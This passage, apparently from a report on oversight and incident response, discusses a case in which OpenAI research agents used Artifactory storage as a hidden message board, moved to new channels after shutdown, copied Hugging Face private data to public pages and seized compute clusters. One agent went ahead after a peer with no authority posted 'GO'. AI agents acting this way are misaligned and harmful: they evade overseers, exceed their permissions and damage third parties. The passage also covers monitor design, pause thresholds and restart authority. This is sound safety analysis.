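Isolating a channel lets the agents' other work continue. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas in Artifactory that agents had used for messages. OpenAI estimates that the part of Artifactory agents used as their main message board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages they sent through the service that month. Closing it early would therefore have stopped most of those messages, at least for a while.

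The agents might then have gone somewhere else. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the incident with another from the same year, in which OpenAI agents working on web-research tasks shared answers by making about 17,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. Simon, who has studied how people communicate in disasters, sees a similar pattern in people who lose their usual means of communication and move to whatever remains. He notes that the two groups of agents shared a development context, so the incidents aren't independent evidence. But together with the board that reappeared in July, they are a good reason to keep looking after closing a channel.

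A rollback restores only what someone has thought to save and restore. Rebuilding Artifactory returned the service to an earlier state, but the agents that built the second board were running on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The company reviewed the records of one of that model's training runs and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. The habit was probably in the model by then, so repairing a server could not remove it. OpenAI later locked away the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and stopped training models derived from it.

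Some effects can't be reversed. After agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data to public pages, the company couldn't make that data private again. By contrast, exchanges could cancel the strangest trades of the Flash Crash because they had a record of every buyer and seller.

Using a mix of models is a form of prevention, because it is too slow to stop anything already under way. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and also took part, which suggests that two models from one company may not differ enough. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies are likely to follow. He recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. A company can do this without replacing any of its agents.

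Human review works best if people receive only a few cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which four automatic layers, from quick checks of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, run before people respond. Reviewers also need options between doing nothing and stopping everything. In Lu and Bengio's proposed design, the software around an agent can request a new plan, add restrictions, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safer fallback.

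### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Most alarms about rare harms are false, so a company that acts only when it is fairly sure will usually act late. How sure it needs to be depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is correct, *H* the cost of the harm that a pause would prevent, and *C* the cost of the pause. On average, pausing is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

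Suppose that pausing a test wastes $5,000 of computing time and that a break-in would cost $1 million. Then the company should pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. If only 7% of alarms are correct, pausing for 100 alarms costs $500,000 and prevents about $7 million of harm. Evidence can therefore justify a short pause even when it is far too weak to accuse anyone.

The same calculation can favour leaving a system alone. The two sellers' high prices cost customers about $200 a day. Suspending both sellers during an investigation would save that $200 but leave customers without the 100 boxes they wanted to buy. Asking the sellers for their cost records would be a better first step.

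The company that loses time to a pause may also not be the one that suffers the harm. Stopping the test in June would have delayed OpenAI's research, while much of the damage from letting it continue fell on Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will set its threshold for pausing too high.

The incident disrupted OpenAI's work much more than stopping one test would have. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the pause would affect later releases.

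Frequent pauses can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Similarly, if purchasing agents learned that bolt suppliers stop accepting large orders when stocks run low, each would have a reason to order early, which would make stocks run low sooner.

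An attacker could set off a circuit breaker deliberately. Someone who can't break into a warehouse's computers might still be able to fake the signal that shuts them down. Attackers gain less from this when pauses are short and limits depend on several measurements.

### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

On 27 June, the on-call staff advised against stopping the test even though they had found agents using a package service as a message board. OpenAI now expects its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

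Responders previously needed evidence of danger to justify a pause. Under this rule, they must pause unless they have evidence of safety. If the June alert had counted as severe, the rule should have led to a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

Responding within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling several clusters. In the futures market, the worst of the fall would have been over before anyone opened the alert. When harm develops in seconds, people have to decide in advance by choosing the limit.

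The power to restart a system matters as much as the power to stop it. The restart on 7 July gave the agents another chance, and the people in charge approved it without understanding what the previous agents had been doing. OpenAI now plans to specify who may approve a restart as well as who may order a stop. It would make sense to let many people stop a test but only a few restart it, and to require a written explanation of the original problem before a restart. Under that rule, somebody in July would have had to explain why agents were sending so much traffic to a service meant for installing software.

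Stopping everything can be difficult even for people with clear authority to do so. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The company is building tools to find and stop tests based on the type of agent or task.

A separate OpenAI case went better. The model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, showed unwanted behaviour during internal use that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. OpenAI had limited the model's use from the start and was watching it. The pause probably caused little disruption, because few people depended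 on the model.

The agents themselves might sometimes raise the alarm. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack, and a few objected on the message board, which no one at the company was reading. DeepMind's whistleblowing agents also sent their complaints to an address that nobody was monitoring. Another OpenAI agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company, then continued when a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". A direct line would have let the objectors reach a person who could stop the test.

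When a harm spreads from one company to another, the company that notices it may be unable to stop it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems two days after detecting it, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents.

The fifty wholesalers are in a harder position, because in an open environment nobody has authority over all their agents. But each supplier still controls its own stock. A supplier that normally sells 10,000 boxes of bolts a week and has sold 8,000 by Tuesday could fill each customer's usual order immediately and hold anything extra until Friday. It wouldn't need to see other suppliers' records or decide which wholesaler was at fault. By Friday, some of the wholesalers might have noticed that the shortage they were preparing for came mostly from one another's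 orders.
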